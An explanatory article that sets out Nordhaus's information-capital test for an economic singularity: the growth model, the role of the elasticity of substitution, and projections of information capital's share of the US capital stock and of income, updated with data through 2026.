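# Nordhaus's information-capital test for an approaching economic singularity

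## What is an economic singularity, and why would information capital take over the economy?

An economic singularity is a hypothetical point after which economic growth accelerates sharply because computers and artificial intelligence can drive production more or less on their own. The idea comes more from computer science than from economics. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Economists mostly left the subject alone until William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and later a Nobel laureate, took it up. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of such a point in US economic statistics. He dated the singularity to the moment when growth passes 20% a year, compared with the usual 2% or 3% in rich economies.

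One of Nordhaus's tests looked at information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets. He found that its share of the country's capital was growing, but so slowly that the singularity looked more than a century away.

The study appeared as a working paper in September 2015, was revised in 2017, and was published in January 2021. All three versions have the same title, include the information-capital test, and conclude that the singularity is not near, but some of the other tests changed. The working paper had six tests on the production side of the economy and one on consumer demand. Nordhaus (2017) dropped two of the six, which looked for faster falls in the price of capital goods and for faster wage growth. He replaced them with a test of how easily capital replaces labour and a check for productivity growth that official statistics miss. *Tracking the economic singularity*,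 a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that follows several of these indicators, lists the same revised six for the version that Nordhaus (2021) published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*.

### Four terms, and a bakery

A bakery's oven, its delivery van, its shopfront and the software in its till all last for years and all help to sell bread. The value of every such asset in the country is the capital stock. Flour doesn't count, because the bakery uses it up, and neither does land, because nobody produced it. The till software and the office laptop are information capital; the oven is not. (Sources differ on whether research and development belongs with the software.)

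After the bakery pays its suppliers, the rest of its revenue goes to its workers and the owners of its capital. The capital share of income is the percentage of the whole economy's income that goes to owners of capital.

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities used, divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their prices. The elasticity is about zero for left and right shoes and very high for two brands of butter.

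Suppose computing gets 10% cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 5% more computing per worker, but each unit costs 10% less, so spending on computing falls by about 5% relative to the wage bill. With an elasticity of 1.25, they use about 12.5% more, and relative spending rises by about 2.5%. With an elasticity of one, the two effects cancel. As computing gets cheaper, its share of costs therefore grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

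### Why cheap computing is not enough

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Trends like this are the main evidence cited by people who expect a singularity, but they need not affect the economy as a whole, because it does not run on computation alone. Consumers, as Nordhaus put it, "cannot eat the electronic output" of their iPhones, and production still takes labour, energy and materials.

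An input's contribution to economic growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of costs. If computing makes up 3% of costs and the effective amount of it grows by 20% a year, it adds 0.6 of a percentage point to annual growth. If that share shrinks as computing gets cheaper, the contribution shrinks too, eventually to very little. Computing can raise the whole economy's growth rate to its own only if its share of costs keeps rising as its price falls, which requires an elasticity of substitution above one.

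Nordhaus illustrated the difference with the example of a cockpit. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it to none, as with a drone, removes the limit.

In 1965, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and economics, expected computers to become able to do anything a person can do, but he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus attributed this to Simon's assumption that capital's share of income is nearly constant, which would not hold if machines could do everything.

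### The model

Nordhaus put the argument into a standard growth model with two inputs. Output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = F(AK, L)

Here A is the productivity of a unit of capital, so AK is "effective" capital. Doubling the number of computers raises effective capital by as much as making each one twice as good. A grows at a constant rate h, and labour grows at a slow constant rate n. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the old capital wears out, so the capital stock grows by sY − δK each year. Nothing else in the model improves, so workers never get better at their jobs.

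Writing g( ) for a growth rate, output growth is a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

g(Y) = α[h + g(K)] + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Under perfect competition it equals capital's share of income, so Nordhaus could look for it in the national accounts. In the equation, more output leads to more saving, which adds capital and raises output again. The strength of this feedback loop depends on α, and how α changes over time depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

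When σ is below one, effective capital becomes abundant, labour becomes the bottleneck, and α drifts towards zero. Output growth falls to n, the growth rate of the workforce, so output per person stops growing. This is gloomier than history because the model allows no improvement in labour. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that an economy with an elasticity of one or less needs technology that makes labour more productive to keep growing, and that such technology has improved by roughly 2% a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

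With σ exactly one, α never moves. Capital and output settle down to grow at the same rate, and solving the equation for that rate gives

g(Y) = [α/(1 − α)]h + n

If capital's share is a third, h is 10% and the workforce is constant, output grows 5% a year. That is fast, but growth stays at 5% however good the computers get.

With σ above one, α climbs towards one. In the limit labour drops out and output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, is then cA, which grows at rate h for ever. Since capital grows at sY/K − δ, output growth becomes

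g(Y) = h − δ + s(Y/K)

and the last term keeps rising. With h at 10% it doubles about every seven years. If saving adds ten percentage points to growth today, it adds twenty in seven years and forty in fourteen. Output remains finite on every date, so this is not a singularity in the mathematician's sense of a curve that reaches infinity on a particular day. The growth rate just has no ceiling.

Nordhaus's singularity needs only steady technical progress, constant saving and an elasticity of substitution above one. The economist Robin Hanson, summarising the working paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, noted that growth speeds up "even though the rate of innovation never changes". Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines ever faster, would show up as a rising h, but Nordhaus held h constant.

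Substitution by consumers has a weaker effect. If people shift their spending towards fast-improving goods, overall growth can rise only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector. The working paper called this a possible singularity, but the 2017 revision used the word only for the production side.

### How fast the share moves

To see how quickly capital's share rises, Nordhaus's model needs a specific form. The usual choice keeps the elasticity constant at σ:

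Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant a sets how much weight capital has to begin with. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, capital's total income is a(AK)^ρ × Y^(1 − ρ) and labour's is (1 − a)L^ρ × Y^(1 − ρ). Divide one by the other and the Y terms cancel:

capital's share / labour's share = [a/(1 − a)] × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

So the ratio of the two shares depends only on effective capital per worker, raised to a power that is positive when σ is above one, zero when σ equals one, and negative when σ is below one.

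With σ = 1.25, the power is 0.2. If capital grows 5% a year, as in the steady case above, and improves by 10% a year while labour stays constant, AK/L grows 15% a year. The ratio of shares then grows by about a fifth of that, 3% a year.

Capital's share of income rises slowly in this model. A share of one third means a ratio of capital income to labor income of 0.5, and a share of 80% means a ratio of 4. At 3% a year, this eightfold rise takes about 70 years, or somewhat less once capital starts to accumulate faster. At first, the share gains only about two thirds of a percentage point a year, so an economy heading for explosive growth would look fairly ordinary for decades.

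### The simulation and the 80% line

Nordhaus found the result surprising, so he ran a numerical simulation to check that it was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%, and it passed 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years.

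That is the source of the 80% threshold in his later projections. It comes from one run of one model, and a different saving rate or pace of improvement would change it. Nordhaus chose the 20% cutoff it corresponds to. The timing is just as sensitive. He added in the revision that slower capital growth greatly lengthens the wait.

Wages soar in the simulation, growing 200% a year by year 80, even as labour's share of income approaches zero. Both results follow from the production function above. With a constant workforce, the wage is proportional to output raised to the power 1/σ, or 0.8, so wages always grow about four fifths as fast as output. Workers therefore get richer but fall further behind the owners of capital.

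Trammell and Korinek credit this result to Nordhaus and show that it holds only if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. If machines are perfect substitutes, better machines don't raise wages. Wages can even fall if better machines draw investment away from the equipment that workers use.

### Only one kind of capital

The model's biggest simplification is that K includes only information capital, while L includes every other input. "Labour" here therefore covers the bakery's oven, van, building, land and gas, as well as the baker.

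In the model, α is the share of all income that goes to information capital, whereas the capital share in the national accounts also includes the return on other capital, such as ovens and office blocks. Information capital's share therefore starts much lower. If it starts at, say, 5%, the ratio of its share to the rest of income has to rise about 76-fold to reach the 80% threshold. At 3% growth a year, that takes roughly 145 years instead of 70.

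It also means that the stock of ovens and vans grows only as fast as the workforce, however rich the economy becomes. In an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter did not believe this slow growth of physical capital or the very high share of information capital that goes with it, but did not think these details changed the overall conclusion. The doubt seems fair, since an economy growing 20% a year would presumably build a lot of factories.

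Land and energy are a harder case, since saving cannot produce more land. An elasticity of 1.25 between information and the whole bundle implies that information can substitute for these too. Nordhaus argued that resource use per unit of output can in theory shrink as fast as output grows. He pointed to computing, where the energy needed per operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. That is good evidence about computers but weaker evidence about other goods, such as bread. Trammell and Korinek work through a milder case, in which land keeps a fixed 5% of income. Growth then no longer accelerates without limit, but full automation still raises its long-run rate more than tenfold.

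If information capital is the only capital in a model, its share of the capital stock is always 100% and cannot rise. The test therefore needs a model in which different kinds of capital compete with each other as well as with workers. Nordhaus applied the same rule again, this time to different kinds of capital. If software and computers substitute for other assets with an elasticity above one, their share of the total value of capital rises as their relative prices fall. Near the singularity, that share should approach 100%.

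## How did Nordhaus measure the share, and why did he put the singularity a century away?

Nordhaus took his figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles the national accounts. BEA publishes the current-cost net stock of private fixed assets. This is roughly what it would cost, at today's prices, to replace all the private buildings, equipment and intellectual property in the country in their present, partly worn-out state. In the working paper, Nordhaus listed the percentage of this total that each kind of information capital made up in three years:

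| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| of which research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The 2017 revision repeats these figures, and the published paper probably relies on them too. Nordhaus (2021) posted the published paper's spreadsheets in *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. One productivity file dates from September 2019, but the capital stock file dates from June 2014, before the working paper came out.

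Houses, offices, factories and other structures made up about 78% of the total in 2012. Equipment of every kind made up 15.7%, and intellectual property 6.4%. The total excludes government assets and a family's own laptop. For information capital to reach 80% of this stock, the share of everything else, including houses, would have to fall to 20%.

### Why he trusted a ratio of current values

Statisticians struggle to measure the price of computers because the product keeps changing. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 on a laptop that is twice as good as last year's $1,000 model. A statistician who notices the improvement records that the price of computing halved and the quantity doubled. One who misses it records no change in either. The information-capital share uses only values, and the value is $1,000 either way.

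Nordhaus therefore considered this test and the one on capital's share of income "largely immune to measurement problems" and perhaps the most useful of the set. His tests of productivity growth and wages are not immune, because if official figures understate how much products have improved, they also understate growth.

The share is not completely immune to errors in the price index, because most of the capital stock was bought in earlier years. To value a laptop that cost $1,000 two years ago, BEA has to adjust the old price using an index. If the price of an equivalent machine fell 20% a year, the laptop is worth $640 before any allowance for wear, but an index that shows a fall of only 10% a year gives $810. An index that misses quality improvements therefore makes the information-capital share look too high. The error shouldn't be large, since computers wear out or become obsolete quickly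 and most of the stock is recent.

### The verdict depends on what counts as information

Nordhaus counted the test as positive for the singularity because he judged that information capital was clearly becoming a more important part of the capital stock. He noted that growth was strongest in intellectual property and was surprised that equipment's share had fallen since 1990. But he never added the rows into a single share, and the result depends on which rows are included.

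If information capital means information processing equipment plus software, its share rose from 1.8% in 1960 to 5.2% in 1990 and 5.3% in 2012. Nearly all the growth came before 1990. Over the next 22 years, as personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread, software's share rose by 0.9 percentage points and equipment's fell by 0.8.

Adding research and development gives shares of 3.3%, 8.0% and 8.9%, which rise, though still slowly. Adding the rest of intellectual property, mainly films, music and books, gives 4.6%, 9.1% and 10.1%.

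Equipment plus software is closer to what the model describes than a measure that also includes research and development, and by that narrower definition the test was barely positive after 1990. The model requires an input that rapidly gets cheaper and then displaces everything else. Research consists largely of the work of scientists and engineers, whose time has not become cheaper as computing has. A rising research share could simply mean that the economy is spending more on expensive labor. There is still a reasonable case for counting research, because a drug formula or an engine design is information and can be as valuable to a firm as its software.

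Even the equipment row covers more than computers. It stood at 1.8% in 1960, when computers' share still rounded to zero, because it also includes telephone networks, medical devices, measuring instruments and photocopiers. BEA (2021) defines information technology more narrowly, counting only computers and communications equipment and putting medical instruments and photocopiers in a separate class.

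The result also depends on the denominator. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab splits the test into three narrower ratios, one of which compares information processing equipment with all nonresidential equipment. On Nordhaus's figures, that ratio was 10% in 1960 and 24% in both 1990 and 2012. So information equipment kept pace with other equipment after 1990. Its share of the whole capital stock fell because equipment in general shrank relative to buildings and intellectual property.

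### Projecting the share to 80%

Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity was by projecting the information-capital share forward at its 1960–2012 growth rate until it reached 80%, the threshold from his simulation. He reported only that this would take more than a century, without specifying which rows he had used. The table below gives new calculations from his figures for four definitions, with the waits counted from 2012.

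| Definition | Years to 80% at 1960–2012 growth | Years on a logistic path | Years at 1990–2012 growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment only | 222 | 326 | never |
| Equipment and software | 131 | 199 | over 3,000 |
| Equipment, software, and research and development | 115 | 184 | about 450 |
| Equipment and all intellectual property | 137 | 220 | about 440 |

The share of equipment and software grew by 2.1% a year between 1960 and 2012. At that rate, it would rise 15-fold, from 5.3% to 80%, by 2143.

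A share cannot grow at a constant rate forever because it would eventually exceed 100%, which this one would do about eleven years later. The logistic path avoids this problem by instead assuming a constant growth rate for the ratio of information capital to all other capital. The share then follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 100%. (The Stanford lab uses the logarithm of this ratio for all its share indicators so that they have no upper or lower limit.) The two methods give almost the same answer while the share is small, but the ratio has to rise 71-fold to reach the threshold, which takes 199 years.

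The figure of over 3,000 years means only that the share had no clear trend after 1990. It comes from a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in 22 years, which is within the rounding error of the published numbers. The most favourable rounding gives about 1,000 years, and the least favourable gives a falling share that would never reach the required level.

Measured by itself, software had the fastest-growing share, which rose by 3.8% a year between 1990 and 2012. Even at that rate, it would take 104 years to reach 80%. The estimate of "more than a century" therefore holds for every definition here, although Nordhaus's choice of starting date helped keep it from being much longer.

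### 80% of what?

The simulation's 80% threshold is for information capital's share of all income, including wages, but Nordhaus projected its share of the value of the capital stock. The two shares can differ a lot because a dollar of computers has to earn more each year than a dollar of buildings.

The reason is the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of using an asset. It has three parts:

user cost = required return + depreciation + fall in price

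Suppose investors want a 7% return on any asset. An office building that loses 3% of its value a year to wear, with no other change in price, must earn 10% of its value each year. A computer that loses 23% to wear and another 10% because new computers are getting cheaper must earn about 40%. At these rates, called user costs, the 5.3% of the capital stock that was equipment and software in 2012 would earn 18% of capital's income. If capital received 40% of national income, information capital would receive about 7% of national income.

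The 40% and 10% are only illustrations. Eden and Gaggl (2017), in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, estimated the actual share of US income that goes to information and communication technology, using BEA data on the value, depreciation and price of each type of asset. They assumed that all assets offer the same overall return, since investors would otherwise move their money. They then found the one rate of return at which the earnings of all the assets add up to capital's total income, and used it to calculate the user cost of each type.

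They estimate that information technology earned 0.63% of income in 1950, 1.20% in 1967 and 4.10% in 2013. Capital of all kinds earned 43% in 2013, so information technology earned a little under a tenth of capital's income. Their definition is close to equipment plus software, but it also includes household computers and phones. If information technology also made up about 5% of their capital stock, each dollar of it earned roughly twice as much as a dollar of other capital, not four times as much as in the illustration. The 4.1% may be slightly high, because the method counts all income that doesn't go to workers, including monopoly profits, as a return on capital.

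The threshold refers to income share, so it makes sense to redo the projection with these numbers. Between 1950 and 2013 the income share grew by 3.0% a year. At that rate it reaches 80% in 100 years, or in 150 years on a logistic path. Using growth since 1967 instead gives 111 and 166 years. Correcting the mismatch brings the date forward by roughly 15% to 25%, and Nordhaus's conclusion still holds, though only barely in the fastest case.

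The mismatch has another consequence, which I find more serious than the change in dates.

Suppose information capital made up the entire capital stock. If capital still received 43% of income, as in 2013, information capital would receive 43% too, barely half of what the threshold requires. To reach the threshold, information capital would also have to take income from workers, and its share of the capital stock doesn't measure whether that is happening. There is some evidence that it has happened. Eden and Gaggl estimate that information technology's share of income rose by 3.5 percentage points between 1950 and 2013, about half of the 6.5 points that labour lost.

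An asset with a small share of income can still add substantially to growth if it is growing quickly. BEA (2026) estimates that capital contributed 1.10 percentage points a year to US growth between 1997 and 2024. Computers and communications equipment contributed 0.22 points of that and software 0.20, together 38% of capital's contribution. These figures weight each asset by its share of income, as the model does. The combined 0.42 points a year is still far below 20% annual growth.

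### Does the rise speed up?

All these projections assume that the pace of the past continues. In Nordhaus's model it doesn't, because capital accumulates faster as growth rises. With a constant workforce, the ratio of information capital's income to all other income grows at

[(σ − 1)/σ] × [h + g(K)]

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, h is the rate at which capital improves and g(K) is the growth of the capital stock. As g(K) rises, so does the growth of the ratio. The logistic path holds that growth constant, so it overstates the wait.

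Letting the share itself grow at a constant rate turns out to be much closer to the model. As long as capital and output grow at about the same rate, g(K) is roughly αh/(1 − α), where α is information capital's share of income. The term h + g(K) then simplifies to h/(1 − α). A share always grows (1 − α) times as fast as the corresponding ratio, so the (1 − α) terms cancel and leave

g(α) = [(σ − 1)/σ] × h

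With Nordhaus's values of 1.25 for σ and 10% for h, the share grows by 2% a year whether it is 5% or 50%. The match with the 2.1% in his data is probably a coincidence, since he picked the values for illustration. But capital lags somewhat behind output when growth is accelerating, which slows the share's growth near the end. The model's path therefore lies between the two projections, nearer to the shorter one. For the income shares since 1950, that gives a date somewhat more than 100 years but well under 150 years after 2013.

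The calculation still takes h and σ as fixed. If machines began to improve faster, or to replace workers more easily, the share would grow at a different rate and the projected date would change. For information capital to receive 80% of income by 2050, its share would have had to grow by more than 8% a year from 2013, compared with 3% a year over the previous six decades.

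## How has the information-capital share moved since 2012?

Information capital's share of the capital stock has grown slowly since 2012, with little sign of speeding up. BEA revises its figures for past years as it improves its methods, so the newest numbers can't simply be added to the end of Nordhaus's table. The table below shows most of his figures recalculated from recent data.

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 | 2019 | 2024 |
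|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Software plus research and development | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| All business equipment | 17.3% | 19.0% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% | – | 3.2–3.7% (estimate) |
| Information equipment and software | 1.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% | – | 4.9–5.4% |
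| Information equipment, software, and research and development | 3.3% | 7.9% | 9.0% | – | 9.9–10.4% |

The totals for all private assets and for business equipment come from BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, updated in October 2025. The software and research figures come from two Federal Reserve series, *Private Domestic Sectors; Nonresidential Software, Current Cost Basis, Level* and *Nonresidential Research and Development, Current Cost Basis, Level*, both updated in January 2026.

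The row for information processing equipment is less certain because its last figure is an estimate, while the first three are Nordhaus's own. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that information equipment fell as a share of business equipment from 2000 to 2015, then recovered to its level of the early 2000s. The share was 24% in 2012 by Nordhaus's figures, partway through that fall, so it should now be at least that high. The upper estimate is based on a share of 28%, which would return information equipment to 3.7% of all private assets.

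Information capital, narrowly defined as equipment plus software, made up about 5% of the capital stock in 1990, 2012 and 2024.

The combined share of software and research and development grew steadily, by 2.0% a year from 1990 to 2012, 2.0% a year from 2012 to 2019, and 1.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. Growth in software's share alone slowed from 3.5% a year before 2012 to 2.0% a year after. Growth in the broadest measure may have sped up a little, from 0.6% a year between 1990 and 2012 to between 0.7% and 1.2% since. Even at 1.2% a year, that measure would take more than 170 years to reach the 80% threshold.

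The revisions are large enough to distort comparisons with Nordhaus's original figures. He had software at 1.6% and research at 3.6% in 2012, compared with 1.4% and 4.0% in the current data. Comparing his 2012 figures with today's 2024 figures would make it look as if software had hardly moved and research had surged. The 2024 figures will probably change too, because BEA plans to revise its estimates from 2021 onward, starting on September 30, 2026 (*Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2026).

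### The price of buildings

Between 2020 and 2024 the value of the software stock rose by 46%, but software's share of the capital stock rose only from 1.6% to 1.7% because the replacement cost of everything else also rose. The value of buildings, the largest part of the total, rose by about 37%.

Most of that increase must have come from higher construction costs. The whole private capital stock gained 28% in 2021 and 2022 alone, more than new construction could add in two years. The higher costs pushed the combined share of software and research down from 6.5% in 2020 to 6.0% in 2022, but it rose to 6.7% by 2024.

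Projections of the combined share can mislead because they depend heavily on the starting year. The share grew by more than 5% a year from 2022 to 2024, and at that rate it would reach 80% in about 47 years. At the average growth rate since 2012, it would take 130 years. The longer period is the better guide, since much of the growth after 2022 only reversed the decline of the previous two years.

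### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford lab launched its tracker in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. For each indicator, the lab asks whether recent values are higher than one would expect if the old trend had stopped in 2010. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the method in roughly these steps:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fit allows for deviations that persist, so that a high year tends to follow another high year.
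2. Use the fitted trend to generate many artificial histories, and fit a new trend to each. The spread of these trends shows how uncertain the original one was.
3. For each new trend, simulate values after 2019, centred on the trend's level in 2010.
4. Compare the latest real figure, averaged over a year, with all the simulated ones.

A figure at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A figure at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral. An indicator that had really stayed flat since 2010 would therefore have about a one in five chance of counting as mild or strong evidence.

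Three of the lab's 12 indicators cover information capital. On July 1, 2026, they stood as follows:

| Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Information processing equipment as a share of nonresidential equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software plus research and development | Mild |
| Software plus research and development as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets | Strong |

These ratings look much more favourable to a singularity than the table above, partly because all three use narrower denominators than Nordhaus's, and none includes houses. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts BEA data on his site *Old/New*, calculates that intellectual property made up 15.1% of the nonresidential stock in 2024. That implies about 13% for software plus research, nearly double their 6.7% share of all private assets. The first indicator leaves out all buildings. Business equipment fell from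 15.6% to 13.2% of private assets between 2012 and 2024, so information equipment had to become a larger share of business equipment just to keep the same share of private assets.

The strong rating also depends on the choice of 2010 as the centre. Software plus research made up 5.1% of all private assets in 2010. Had the share kept growing at its 1990–2012 rate, it would have reached 6.7% in 2024, which is exactly where it was. Measured against the old trend, nothing unusual happened. Measured against a flat line at 5.1%, the same figure looks like a big increase. (The lab uses the nonresidential denominator, but the logic is the same.)

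The lab did this deliberately so that a continued upward trend would count as evidence. That choice is defensible because, in Nordhaus's model, information capital's share of income grows at a roughly constant rate for most of the way to the singularity, so someone waiting for the share to accelerate might wait too long. But a strong rating means only that a slow rise has continued, which is no reason to think the singularity is closer than Nordhaus estimated.

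The same choice makes the test harder to pass for the equipment indicator. That share was falling before 2019, so the 2010 level is higher than where the trend ended, and a small rebound would not have been enough for a mild rating.

The mild rating for software is harder to take seriously. Software was 25.9% of software plus research in 2024, the same as in 2001. The ratio has stayed between about 24% and 26% since 2000, and it was near the lower end in 2010, so measuring from that year shows a rise.

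The lab updates its ratings monthly, but BEA publishes the capital stock once a year. The July 2026 ratings for these three indicators therefore use the stock at the end of 2024, before most of the recent surge in AI spending.

### Why an investment boom moves the stock slowly

Businesses bought $178.7 billion of computers and related equipment in 2024 and $270.8 billion in 2025, an increase of just over half, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment* series. In the first quarter of 2026 they bought at an annual rate of $384 billion. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, collects this and other public data on AI investment. According to the Federal Reserve data behind the note, capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other major technology firms rose from $37 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $156 billion in the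 first quarter of 2026, though some of that spending is unrelated to AI.

Spending on computers is a flow, whereas the information-capital share measures a stock. New spending adds to that stock, but depreciation reduces it, and computers depreciate very quickly.

Suppose computers lose a third of their value every year to wear and falling prices. If businesses buy $149 billion of them a year, as they did in 2023, the stock settles at about $450 billion, where the yearly loss roughly equals purchases. That is 0.6% of a $70 trillion capital stock.

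Now suppose purchases jump to $384 billion a year and stay there. After one year, two thirds of the old stock's value is left, about $300 billion, and the new purchases bring the total to $680 billion. After two years it is $840 billion, and after five about $1.06 trillion. Annual losses grow with the stock, so it levels off at about $1.15 trillion, where losses equal purchases. If the rest of the capital stock hasn't changed, the computers' share is then 1.6%.

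A boom that multiplies spending on computers by 2.6 eventually adds one percentage point to the information-capital share, which then stops rising. To keep it rising, spending on computers would have to keep growing faster than the rest of the capital stock. If information capital made up 80% of today's stock and lost value as quickly as computers do, replacing what wore out or became obsolete would cost almost $19 trillion a year, well over half of US GDP.

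The real figures show the same gap between investment and stock. Poleg finds that intellectual property accounted for 40.5% of new nonresidential investment in 2024, but also 41.5% of depreciation. Poleg also calculates that of every $100 businesses spent on equipment that year, only $13.60 added to the stock, while the rest offset depreciation. For structures, $32.40 of every $100 added to the stock.

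The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) gives early figures for stocks at the end of 2025, including government assets. Although computer purchases rose by half that year, equipment of all kinds rose only from 11.7% to 11.8% of the total, and intellectual property from 7.8% to 8.0%. The value of structures grew by $3 trillion, more than twice the combined gain of equipment and intellectual property.

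The boom is continuing, and its effect on the stock will be larger in 2026. BEA's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* reached an annual rate of $1.56 trillion in the first quarter, up 19% on a year earlier. If growth like that continued for a decade, the information-capital share would rise much faster than in any projection from the 1960–2012 data, but five quarters of such growth are too few to tell whether it will last.

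Imports complicate the information-capital share less than they complicate GDP. Soto and colleagues estimate that in the first quarter of 2026, computer purchases added 0.59 percentage points to annualised GDP growth, while net trade in computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. But a server imported from Taiwan counts in full towards the US capital stock once an American firm installs it in the United States.

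### Data centres and dearer chips

The national accounts classify a data centre's servers as information processing equipment but its building as a structure, like a warehouse or shopping mall. The building therefore lowers the information-capital share in Nordhaus's calculation.

Buildings used only to house computers could reasonably be counted as information capital too, but including them would make little difference so far. Private data-centre construction rose from an annual rate of about $9 billion at the start of 2021 to $59 billion in May 2026. The total for 2021 to 2025 was roughly $127 billion, or 0.2% of the private capital stock. Soto and colleagues point out that most of a data centre's value is not in the building.

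The information-capital share uses current prices, so it can rise because computers get more expensive, without any increase in computing power. The export price of Korean memory chips rose by 28% between May 2025 and May 2026, as AI firms bought up the supply. The Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory.

A $100,000 server might contain $30,000 worth of memory. If memory prices rise by 28%, an identical server costs $108,400, so a firm that buys one adds 8.4% more to the capital stock for the same machine. Once the official price index reflects the increase, the servers firms already own gain value as well.

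An increase in the share caused by higher prices is poor evidence for a singularity, because Nordhaus's argument requires the share to rise as computing gets cheaper. Firms that keep buying memory at higher prices are probably doing so because demand for AI exceeds the supply of chips and they have no good alternative.

But memory is only one component, and processors have kept getting cheaper for the work they do. In the Federal Reserve data, Nvidia's A100 chip cost about $38 per trillion operations a second in late 2020, and its B200 cost about $15 in early 2025. That is a fall of around 20% a year, much slower than the 53% a year Nordhaus estimated for computing over the long run, though his measure covers the full cost of a computation and not just the chip.

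Higher prices have already raised the value of business equipment in general. The stock gained $1.84 trillion between 2020 and 2024, but net investment (purchases minus depreciation) in BEA's *Private domestic investment* series was only $0.67 trillion over those four years. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore came from the rising cost of replacing equipment that businesses already owned. The figures cover trucks and machine tools as well as computers, so they don't show how much of the change in the information-capital share came from prices. Separating price changes from quantity changes would require comparing the value of information equipment with an estimate of its quantity, which depends on measuring computer quality, a problem Nordhaus had hoped to avoid.

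## What do the paper's other tests show, and could any of them give early warning?

Of the other tests in Nordhaus's working paper, only the one on capital's share of income favoured a singularity. That share was rising at a pace that would take it to 80% around 2100. Of the two replacement tests in the 2017 revision, one failed and the other was ambiguous.

The table covers both sets of tests. A dash marks a test that the Stanford lab's tracker leaves out.

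| Sign of a singularity | Version | What Nordhaus found | Result | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper | Both | It shifted slightly away from them | Negative | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Both | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below its 1950s peak | Negative | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year |
| Capital's share of income rises | Both | Up 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive | 47.2%, a record |
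| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Working paper | A slow fall, except for computers | Negative | – |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Both | The ratio fell 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative | – |
| Wage growth rises | Working paper | 1.1% a year in 2000–13, down from 2.0% in the 1990s | Negative | Probably under 2.1% |
| Capital readily replaces labour | Later versions | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous | – |
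| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Later versions | No sign of it in industries that use IT | Negative | – |

### Productivity and wages

The productivity growth test matters most because a singularity would, almost by definition, involve faster productivity growth. Nordhaus noted that the test can give a false alarm, because productivity growth can speed up for other reasons.

Productivity growth has shown no warning sign so far. US output per hour of work rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a faster annualised rate for the third quarter alone, but the equivalent rate for manufacturing was only 0.3%. Single quarters are also noisy.

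Nordhaus measured wages by comparing hourly pay with the price of what workers produce. This measure equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of income. Since output per hour rose 2.1% while labour's share was at or near a record low, wages probably grew by less than 2.1%. That rate is ordinary, as Nordhaus found wage growth of 1.8% a year for 1960–90.

### Capital's share of income

Workers received 52.8% of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Nordhaus's test counts the remaining 47.2% as capital income. If that share rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80% in 2096, close to the date he gave a decade before the 2026 data.

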